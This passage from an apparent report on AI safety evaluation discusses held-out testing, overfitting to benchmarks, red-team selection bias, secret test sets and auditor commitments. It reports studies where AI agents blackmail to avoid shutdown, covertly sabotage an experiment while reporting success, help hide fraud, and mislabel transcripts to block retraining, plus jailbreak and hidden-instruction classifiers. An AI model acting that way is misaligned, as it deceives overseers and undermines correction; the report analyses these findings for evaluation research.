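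This was a deliberate attack using 32,768 random routers, which ordinary developers do not submit. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. Their results show that good experience with single-score benchmarks is not enough reason to trust a safety suite with many scores, particularly if automated agents can make submissions with little effort.

This result is in some tension with the advice to test in several conditions. Yu and colleagues found that choosing for several conditions at once reduces the fit to any one of them, while Allouah and Duchi found that reporting many scores makes it easier to fit the items. A tester can limit both kinds of fitting by running the system in many conditions and telling the developers only one combined result, such as whether it beat the previous version overall. To learn what went wrong, developers can use a separate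 set of development conditions that plays no part in the final claim.

If developers need to compare models by criterion, it helps to fix the criteria in advance. Allouah and Duchi show that when users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria must grow in proportion to k, rather than log k, before the higher penalty applies. This holds only if the leaderboard withholds the full list of scores, since anyone who has the list can combine the scores freely.

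### Disclosing what the developers saw

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want researchers to label any result obtained by using the test domain for selection and to state how they limited access to that domain. Singh and colleagues ask the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three per company at a time.

A safety report could follow the same principle by stating how many versions the developers scored in the condition, what feedback they received each time, and which decisions followed. For a language model, the report should include changes to safety training, since developers such as Anthropic revise that training in response to their own evaluations. Readers could then estimate M and calculate a margin to allow for fitting to the items. No comparable formula exists for fitting to the shift, so readers would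 also need a score from a condition that influenced none of those decisions.

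## What makes a red-team test new

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for situations in which a system fails. These situations may not be new to the developers, because red-teamers and developers often read the same papers and work from the same lists of known dangers. Red-teaming seems a natural source of held-out conditions because it aims to surprise the developers, but this overlap threatens the fourth premise of a held-out shift test, that the condition was new to the people who built the system and the test.

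### Three senses of "new"

A test can be new because somebody wrote it after training ended. It can also be new because nobody used it to build the system, which philosophers of science call use-novelty. Or it can be unlike anything that developers and testers have tried before.

A test can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in May, and the training included harmful requests written in the ROT13 cipher. New ROT13 requests written in June are later than the model and were not used to build it, but the idea behind them is old. If somebody wrote requests in an obscure cipher years ago and never showed them to anyone, those requests are older than the model but still use-novel. If a tester invents a disguise in April and shows it to the developers, who then train on it, the idea is original but the test is no longer held out.

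The date is the easiest of the three to document and, taken alone, the least informative.

### Does predicted evidence count for more?

Philosophers have long disputed the same question in science. A theory predicts a piece of evidence if nobody used that evidence to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* surveys the positions. Ronald Giere argued that evidence cannot support a hypothesis built to fit it. John Maynard Keynes and Colin Howson denied that the distinction affects how much the evidence supports the hypothesis. Many philosophers now hold a position in between.

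Patrick Maher's coin example shows why prediction seems to matter. One person watches 99 tosses, records them and guesses the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, but only the second person's last entry deserves much trust, because 99 correct predictions suggest that this person has a method. Marc Lange replied that the difference disappears if the 99 results follow an obvious pattern, such as strict alternation. He thinks it matters whether the entries are connected or are an arbitrary collection of separate claims. Safety training that adds one refusal for each published attack may resemble the arbitrary list, in which 99 correct entries are no evidence about the next.

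In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall uses the structure of a theory to distinguish prediction from accommodation, and denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which leaves open the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the light and dark bands in a two-slit experiment. The bands then support the completed theory only if other evidence supports the core. If the completed theory then predicts the result of a one-slit experiment, that result supports the core as well.

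The core claim in a safety case might be that a training method teaches a model to recognise harmful requests in any disguise. ROT13 examples in the training data are then like the sodium bands. If the model refuses more harmful requests written in ROT13 after training, the training worked for ROT13, but this result supports the general claim only if something else already supports it.

Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the evidence, rather than whether they used it. Developers who trained a model on ROT13 examples could test this by training a second model without them. If the second model also refuses ROT13 requests, the developers didn't need the examples. The MOOD benchmark does something similar by leaving known failures out of its guards' training data.

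*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) offers a different explanation. In its example, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Real data contain errors, and a theory overfits when it matches the data so closely that it matches the errors too. Penny's correct predictions are evidence that she avoided this mistake, which Annie may have made. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

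One such guard is a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k

Here M is a family of curves, L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters improve the fit, and the formula subtracts a penalty for each one. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or theories whose scores anyone can calculate, their histories add nothing. They matter when an outsider doesn't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them.

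Readers of safety results are usually in that outsider's position. A language model can have billions of weights, far more than any safety test has items, so k can't be used to correct for what the training may have fitted. The formula also covers only new data from the same source, as do the margins for reused test sets.

Deborah Mayo points out that building a hypothesis from data is sometimes harmless. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Someone who calculates a class's average exam score has built a claim from the data, but a false claim about the average could not have matched the scores. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on 200 requests and it then refuses all 200, the developer has excellent evidence that it refuses those requests. That result is weak evidence about other requests, because a model that had learned to refuse only those 200 would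 have done just as well.

### Two teams with the same test and score

Suppose two companies each test a language model on the same 200 harmful requests, and each model responds safely to 190. The first company wrote the test before training its model, while the second wrote it afterwards and happened to choose the same requests. Is the second company's 95% stronger evidence that its model is safe?

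It does not if the two models are known to have identical weights, because whatever the second result shows about one model is equally true of the other. This is Hitchcock and Sober's case in which Penny and Annie propose the same theory.

Normally the models differ and an outsider sees only the scores. The first company could have trained on its test and the second could not. To see how much this matters, take some invented numbers. Half of all models are safe across the whole range that the claim covers, and a safe model scores this well 95% of the time. An unsafe model does so 20% of the time if nobody used the test, and 90% of the time if its developers trained on it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model with this score is safe is

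- 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83% if nobody used the test;
- 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51% if the developers trained on it;
- 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 63% if an outsider thinks the two histories equally likely.

The date of the test is not part of the calculation. It matters only as a clue to whether the developers used the test. If the first company sealed its test and can show that nobody involved in training knew the contents, the same 83% applies to its result.

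A false history would then mislead people about the strength of the evidence. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who already has her data, presents the result as a prediction and then obtains it again. Her deception seems to undercut her results, and a natural explanation is that she pretends to have more support than she has. A company that trained on its test and called it held out would be overstating its support in the same way.

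Writing the test afterwards also creates a problem that the philosophers' example leaves out. Penny and Annie get their data from nature, whereas a safety tester creates the evidence. The second company's staff could talk to the finished model before they wrote the requests, so they may have learned where it does badly and avoided those areas, perhaps without meaning to. Sealing a test before training protects against this and also keeps the test from influencing the model, so a sealed test can be better evidence than one written later. Its disadvantage is that the people who write it can't know what the finished model will be able to do.

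Neither arrangement helps if the training data and the test come from the same public list of dangers. An unsafe model that has learned the list may pass about as often as one trained on the test.

### Leaving out whole datasets of malicious prompts

Some of this can be measured. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that label prompts as malicious or benign. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in material that a model processes for a user, such as emails. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two that shared a task, leaving 17. The main classifier uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to label each prompt based on a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt.

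Ordinary cross-validation pools all the prompts and divides them at random into parts, here five. The researcher trains the classifier on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Every test prompt is new to the classifier, but the training data includes other prompts from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on 16 datasets and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. It follows the same pattern as leave-one-domain-out selection, but is used here to measure performance.

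With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying language model, the classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks malicious prompts above benign ones, was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The official test sets for six of the datasets did not reveal this gap, since the AUROC on them was 0.997. For one of the six datasets, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the classifier had trained on none of that dataset. For another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

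One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these sources can label the prompt correctly. When Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source from the same activations, it was right 89.1% of the time. Recognising the source can't be the whole explanation, because the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt.

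Fomin then held out whole categories of attack, training the classifier without any dataset of the held-out type. Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8. The table shows accuracy by category.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
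| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of direct harmful requests resemble each other closely in the model's activations. When Fomin held out one, the other remained in training and prepared the classifier for it. The loss of training data cannot explain the 26.5-point fall, since the two datasets together make up less than 1% of the prompts. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category changed little, because the datasets within each were quite different. The names people give to types of attack are therefore an unreliable guide to what is new to a classifier. A tester has to measure the similarity or try holding out both single datasets and whole categories.

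The true gap may be somewhat larger than these figures. For the language models other than Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin chose the layer of activations to read by its leave-one-dataset-out score, which is a mild form of selection leakage. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, also had exact duplicates in other datasets, so the classifier had an unfair advantage on some benign prompts that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

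Leave-one-dataset-out testing recreates use-novelty after the fact, using attacks that were already published. Fomin notes that it understates the gap in deployment when the datasets share a method, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. Finding failures of a kind that no dataset contains requires an active search.

### What broad exploration found in summer 2026

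In 2025, Anthropic and its collaborators published experiments in which language models acting as autonomous agents blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on the original scenario, but the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures. They thought of situations in which an agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran models from six developers in them and read the transcripts. They describe four kinds of failure:

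- **Covert sabotage.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, secretly disabled part of an experiment it objected to and reported that the run had succeeded.
- **Assisting fraud.** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and removed a suspicious payment from the records.
- **Mislabelling.** Claude models acting as judges gave false labels to transcripts when a true label would have helped train away behaviour they approved of.
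- **Coaching a whistleblower.** Claude Opus 4.5, after the simulation blocked its own attempt to contact outsiders, supplied a hesitant employee with evidence and drafted a message for her to post.

They then ran fixed versions of the scenarios 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action, and the other ten models took none in their 200 combined runs.

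These results show that a good score on the blackmail tests does not rule out serious failures elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's safety training transferred. The worst sabotage came from a Google model, which Anthropic did not train. The Claude failures are more relevant, but Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without the training that reduced blackmail. That training could have made all four failures rarer without eliminating any.

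The mislabelling was also the least like anything already tried, because the researchers had no hypothesis about it before they noticed it in transcripts from other audits. In those transcripts, a Claude judge had mislabelled cases where Claude models refused instructions. To test this, the researchers took 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions and asked judges whether the model had complied. When they told Claude Mythos Preview that developers would use transcripts labelled as non-compliant to discourage non-compliance in future models, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When they told it that developers would instead use transcripts labelled as compliant to discourage compliance, the rate was 16.7%, although the transcripts and correct answers were the same.

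### Scenarios kept because a model failed them

A red team naturally keeps the scenarios that produce failures and discards the rest. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the resulting failure rates hard to interpret.

Suppose a red team drafts 1,000 scenarios. Models A and B each fail 50 of them, but only ten scenarios are failed by both. If the team searches with model A and keeps the 50 scenarios it fails, A's failure rate on the finished test is 100% and B's is 20%. If B is A's successor, failures appear to have fallen by four-fifths, even though both models fail 5% of the original 1,000 scenarios.

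Chance can produce the same illusion with a single model. If A fails each scenario at random in 5% of runs, one run of each draft will again produce about 50 failures. On a second run of those 50, A will fail only two or three, and a developer who had made an irrelevant change in between might conclude that the change had worked.

Lynch and colleagues warn about this selection effect. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fraud scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A low failure rate for another model may mean only that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that it would fail. Their 95% intervals don't account for this. The interval is about 34% to 74% for 11 failures in 20 runs, and zero to about 16% for no failures. These intervals measure the uncertainty from repeating the same scenario, not how often a model would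 misbehave across similar situations.

Small revisions to a scenario can also change the rate. In earlier versions of the whistleblower scenario, where the human intermediary was more active, Opus 4.5 disclosed information to outsiders more often. In the final version it did so in none of its 20 runs. That count covers only disclosures by the model itself, so it would exclude the coaching that made Opus 4.5 the main case study.

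The bias affects later models in particular. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an updated tool for automated audits, advises scenario writers to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Older models misbehave more readily, so they help show whether a scenario can provoke misbehaviour at all. Scenarios kept after this process have already made an older model misbehave, but they may not yet reflect the weaknesses of newer models. *Petri 2.0* also reports that recent models do better than their predecessors on most measures. That may well be true, but the filtering would tend to exaggerate the improvement.

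Some conclusions hold despite the selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro did sabotage the experiment, regardless of how the researchers found the scenario. The mislabelling comparison is also fairly robust, because it uses the same judge and transcripts and changes only the stated consequence. But the researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about. The much lower rates for other developers' models, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5, therefore do not show that those models would label honestly when their own values were at stake.

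To estimate a failure rate, a red team can set a standard in advance, keep every draft that meets it, including those that no model fails, and report results for the whole set. To compare models, it can search equally hard against each one and count how many drafts it takes to find a failure. Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared versions of their scenarios as the next step. These would make results easier to compare, but the bias would remain if the shared set consisted only of scenarios that particular models had already failed.

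### Automated generators and their habits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. Finished evaluations also become obsolete, according to Anthropic, because they can contaminate the training data of new models and because models can become too capable for the test to measure what it was meant to. Programs that write new scenarios on demand reduce both problems, but it is less clear that their scenarios are new in the sense that matters for the fourth premise.

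Petri, the tool that Lynch and colleagues used, starts from short written instructions called seeds. An "auditor" model turns each seed into a conversation, playing the users and simulating the tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic says the process begins, like manual testing, with a person's hypothesis about what a model might do. Bloom, a companion tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), is more targeted. The researcher specifies a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is.

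Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with human labels and reliably separate ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. This is good evidence that Bloom detects the behaviour it is set up to test, but it doesn't show that the scenarios cover the situations in which the behaviour would occur in use. Bloom also cannot measure a behaviour that nobody has thought to specify.

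Petri's seeds also reflect the choices of the people who wrote them. Version 2.0 has 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Anthropic recommends drawing ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, which are also the obvious sources for developers designing safety training. It cautions that absolute scores mean little because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Doubling the number of seeds about deception could roughly double an unchanged model's deception score.

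The number of transcripts can make such a test look more varied than it is. Anthropic ran each model on every seed once with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three judges from different developers score each transcript. This gives 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model from only 181 starting ideas. Using different auditors and judges reduces the influence of any one model's habits on how a scenario unfolds and how it is scored, but it doesn't help test for a danger that is missing from the seeds.

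An auditor's own values can also affect the result. Lynch and colleagues added a final step to Petri audits in which the auditor labelled the tested model's behaviour. They told the auditor that a non-compliant label would lead to training that removed the model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 auditors gave the wrong label in all ten runs, and GPT-5.4 auditors in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs. Petri normally leaves scoring to a separate judge, but Claude judges made the same kind of error in the other experiments.

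Petri's default seeds also give little reason to think a test is use-novel for a new model, because Petri has been public since October 2025. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A tester can write private seeds, but an auditor model may still develop them in familiar ways.

Fomin's method suggests how to check for this. A tester could train a classifier to guess which author or generator produced a scenario. If it usually succeeds, the scenarios contain recognisable patterns that a model could also learn. The tester could then train a model's safety behaviour on scenarios from all but one generator and test it on scenarios from the one left out. Fomin's simple classifiers took minutes to retrain for each omitted dataset, but retraining a language model each time could be prohibitively expensive. Comparing a finished model's scores across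 generators is cheaper, and a large difference would be a warning. Similar scores would be less informative, because generators built on language models trained on much the same web text may all omit the same danger.

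## Who writes, holds and retires the test conditions

After writing a new condition, a tester has to keep it from the developers and convince outsiders that the developers have not seen it. Whether the tester can do both depends on who writes the test, who holds it, who may run systems on it and when it is retired. These arrangements mainly protect the premises that scores on the condition did not guide development and that the condition was new to the people who built the system and the test.

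### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Leak it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authors | Developers prepare for a test they helped to write | Both groups read the same lists of known dangers |
| Secret test items | Developers train on the items or close variants | Developers learn from the scores |
| A fixed number of queries | Developers try versions until one passes | A few detailed scores reveal what to change |
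| Coarse feedback, such as "better" or "not better" | Scores show developers which condition to work on | Many coarse answers add up |
| A plan registered in advance | The tester decides afterwards which scores count | The plan itself measures the wrong thing |
| A published hash of the sealed test | The tester changes items after seeing the system | Somebody saw the items before the test |
| A retirement date | Knowledge of the test spreads with repeated use | The test leaks before that date |

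Registering a plan and publishing a hash constrain the tester rather than the developers. Medical researchers register trials in advance so that readers can check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers set out to measure. For a safety test, the plan would specify the system version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the passing score. Such a plan would have mattered for the driving guard that halved pedestrian collisions but raised the driving score by only half a point, because without one a tester could have chosen afterwards which result to report.

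A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. The tester publishes the hash when sealing the test and releases the file after testing ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since then, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

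The file needs to contain a long random string. Otherwise, a developer could guess the contents of a short test, hash each guess and look for a match. The plan also has to state how many sealed files exist, or a tester could seal ten tests and open only the one with the most convenient result. A hash cannot prove that the developers never saw the file, so readers depend on the custodian's records of who had access.

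### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crash-tests and rates cars. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which 25% of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. The test simulates a front corner hitting a tree or pole, an impact that bypasses a typical vehicle's main front structure. An older test with 40% overlap no longer distinguished between cars, because most models had earned good ratings in it for more than a decade.

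Carmakers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating. IIHS engineers then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated good. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. In the RAV4, the maximum intrusion into the cabin was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

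The RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on their two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material on one side only, which an inspector could not have seen.

Some of the differences had other causes. Supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between crashes. The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but it missed a good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Mueller and Nolan (2016) explain in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that the ratings cover the dummy's movements and injuries as well as the car's structure.

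Results from the older test, which uses a 40% overlap, make it more likely that carmakers had designed for the rating. When the engineers ran it on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and driver-side tests in right-hand-drive countries strike the right side of the car, so carmakers had reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it always did so on the left.

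The carmakers hadn't cheated, and IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. The protection there was real, and more driver-side crash tests would have confirmed it. But the carmakers had fitted the shift, in the sense used earlier for models chosen on one test domain, and only a different test condition could reveal this. The seven crashes show that a good rating for the driver's seat was a poor guide to protection in the passenger's seat, but not whether passengers were any worse off than before 2012.

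The passenger's side then stopped being a held-out condition. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top 2018 award. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018) reports that five of the seven small SUVs in a new round earned a good rating in April 2018. This helped passengers, but IIHS could no longer use the passenger's side to test how well protection carried over to a crash that carmakers had not prepared for.

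### Choosing the condition by lot

Suppose IIHS had announced in 2012 that it would toss a coin to decide which side of each car to crash. A carmaker that strengthened only one side would have risked a bad rating half the time. IIHS would have run no extra crashes, and it could have published both conditions in full, because only the result of the toss had to stay secret.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe an economic model of this kind of arrangement by Florian Ederer and others. An employer announces two possible ways of weighting an employee's results and picks one at random, so the employee has to spread effort over all the tasks. This scheme can beat the best fully transparent one if the employee dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. Both conditions seem plausible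 for an AI developer facing a safety test.

European rules for approving automated vehicles give the authorities some of this freedom. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It lets the technical service, which carries out tests for the approval authority, choose combinations of values such as the car's speed, the position of an obstacle and the curve of the lane. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets out a minimum list of traffic scenarios but lets the authority select the test values.

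An authority can therefore surprise a manufacturer with an unusual speed or angle, but less easily with a new kind of event. Changing the speed or angle only tests new values of factors the manufacturer already knows about. If the published scenarios never vary some factor, as IIHS never varied the side of the car, choosing values at random will not reveal that a system depends on that factor.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

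AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chat system gives hazardous answers. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, each split equally among 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade systems. According to the 2025 paper, 10% of the practice set was public and the rest was available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 prompts in it as public.

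MLCommons drew the practice prompts and the secret official prompts at random from one pool, so both sets contain the same kinds of prompt. A model that had memorised the practice prompts would do worse on the official ones, which would expose the memorisation. But the split does almost nothing to detect a model whose safety training happened to suit the style of the pool, because that model would do equally well on both sets.

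Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of the prompts, so MLCommons could instead have put two suppliers' work in the practice set and reserved the third's for grading. It could also have held out one type of user, since every prompt imitates either a naive user who asks directly or one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. *AILuminate* acknowledges that neither type represents an expert attacker who adapts to the system's replies.

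MLCommons also conceals which language models it uses to judge the answers. A developer with access to the same judges could use them to filter its system's answers and get a perfect score even if the system weren't perfectly safe. This precaution applies to any benchmark with an automated judge.

Even secret prompts become less useful over time. MLCommons (2026) plans to retire prompts based on their measured performance, for instance when nearly every system passes them or when they no longer distinguish between systems. It will replace them with reserve prompts, and each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when, how and why.

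Retiring the prompts that every model handles well keeps a ranking informative, but it complicates a safety claim because a model's score can fall even though its behaviour has not changed. Failure rates are similarly hard to interpret when a red team keeps only the scenarios that produced failures. MLCommons intends to rebalance the difficulty of the set after each change, which should reduce the problem. Retiring prompts on a fixed date would avoid it, since the tester would remove easy and hard prompts together, but a leaked prompt would sometimes stay in use too long.

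Test prompts can also leak in a way that no split can prevent. To test a commercial model, the evaluator normally sends every prompt to the developer's servers, where the company could record it. People who sit an exam forget most of the questions, as Truong and colleagues point out, but a server log keeps what it records. MLCommons uses agreed channels so that providers don't block its prompts as abuse, which also means that providers can identify the test traffic.

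In August 2026 Google announced a technical remedy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a sealed computing environment. Google cannot see the prompts, and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. The partners include MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The environment runs on Google's cloud, so outsiders have to trust the cryptographic proof that it works as described. If it does, an evaluator can use the same sealed prompts on several models without revealing them to the developers. Developers could still prepare for the type of prompt and would learn from any scores the evaluator gave them.

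### Who could see FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote new problems for the set, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private to avoid contamination. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but it is relevant here because the dispute over it was about who held the problems.

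On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing this sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. In January 2025 Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with its contributors, and said it was preparing a held-out portion of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

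When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. This result isn't evidence of a leak, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI may have given its version more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. But OpenAI had held the answers and run the December test itself, so outsiders had no good way to rule out a leak.

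Selection leakage can still occur even if a company promises not to train on a test. A written agreement would therefore also have to limit how many versions the company scores and require it to report them all.

The held-out portion is an improvement, because a model that had learned the solutions to the other problems should do noticeably worse on it. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. If the true success rate is 25%, chance alone moves the score by up to about 12 points either way in 95% of cases. Like AILuminate's official prompts, the held-out problems also belong to the same project as the others, so they can't show how a model would do on a different kind of mathematics.

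### The case against secret tests

The FrontierMath dispute supports the general objection that outsiders have to trust whoever holds a secret test. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) focus on companies that sell training data to AI developers and also run private leaderboards that rank those developers' models. Such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. Even if its staff are honest, the people who wrote the training answers may prefer models that answer as they would.

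To measure this second effect, the researchers had two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stand in for the expert staff of rival companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set. Both models then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time.

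GPT-4o's preference is too close to an even split to be meaningful on its own, but the 11.6-point gap between the judges is much too large to be due to chance. The bias appeared even though no test question had leaked, so keeping questions secret does not prevent it. The simulation can't establish how strongly human experts would favour models they had helped train, and Bansal and Maini note that they do not see the effect in the rankings of Scale AI, the company they use as their main example. They propose separating the organisations that supply training data from those that evaluate models, and requiring evaluators to disclose their clients.

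Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to notice. OpenAI's engineers could find the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they had access to the tasks and their tests. In a sealed safety test, a wrong scoring rule could keep marking cautious behaviour as failure for years.

Truong and colleagues reply that a benchmark can keep its content private and its design public. They cite the SAT, the US college admission test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also cite the face recognition test run by NIST, the US standards agency, which withholds its images from the companies it tests but publishes detailed results.

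This answers most of the objection, but they would keep too much hidden. Their "content" includes the rule for scoring an answer and the method of combining scores. Mistakes in these do the most damage to a safety claim, and a developer gains little from knowing, for example, that a cautious stop counts as safe. AILuminate has a better division because it publishes its standard for acceptable answers and keeps the judge models that apply it secret.

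To catch errors in the test items, an evaluator can show the sealed test to a reviewer who has no ties to the developer and who signs a confidentiality agreement. After retiring the test, the evaluator can publish it with the graded answers. Readers can then find any remaining mistakes, although only after the test has been used, and knowing that the test will be published gives the evaluator a reason to be careful.

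### What the auditors of December 2026 have to do

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise goes back to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that they signed with President Trump on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

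- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

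None of these published commitments gives the auditor control over test conditions. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, and a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to review tests its own staff wrote, ran and scored. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism fits the commitments as the White House has announced them.

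An auditor could help with held-out testing without writing any scenarios, by reading the log of which versions the company scored and when, checking sealed files against their hashes, and asking who had access. The contracts between the companies and their auditors could provide for these checks, as could the minimum standards due in January. A firm that helped design a model's safety training should not also write the model's held-out test, for the same reason that Desai distrusts an auditor who helped design the controls under review.

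### A protocol for twelve scenario families

A small evaluator can put most of these safeguards in place with a modest budget. For example, it might have money for twelve families of scenarios to test whether a language model refuses harmful requests in disguises absent from its safety training. Each family would use one kind of disguise for 100 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The harmless requests would identify a model that refuses everything unusual.

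Four small teams write three families each, without seeing one another's drafts. None of the writers works for the developer, and each team lists the papers and incidents it drew on. The evaluator checks that every request has a clearly acceptable answer and keeps requests that no model fails. If two teams devise nearly the same disguise, one of them writes a replacement.

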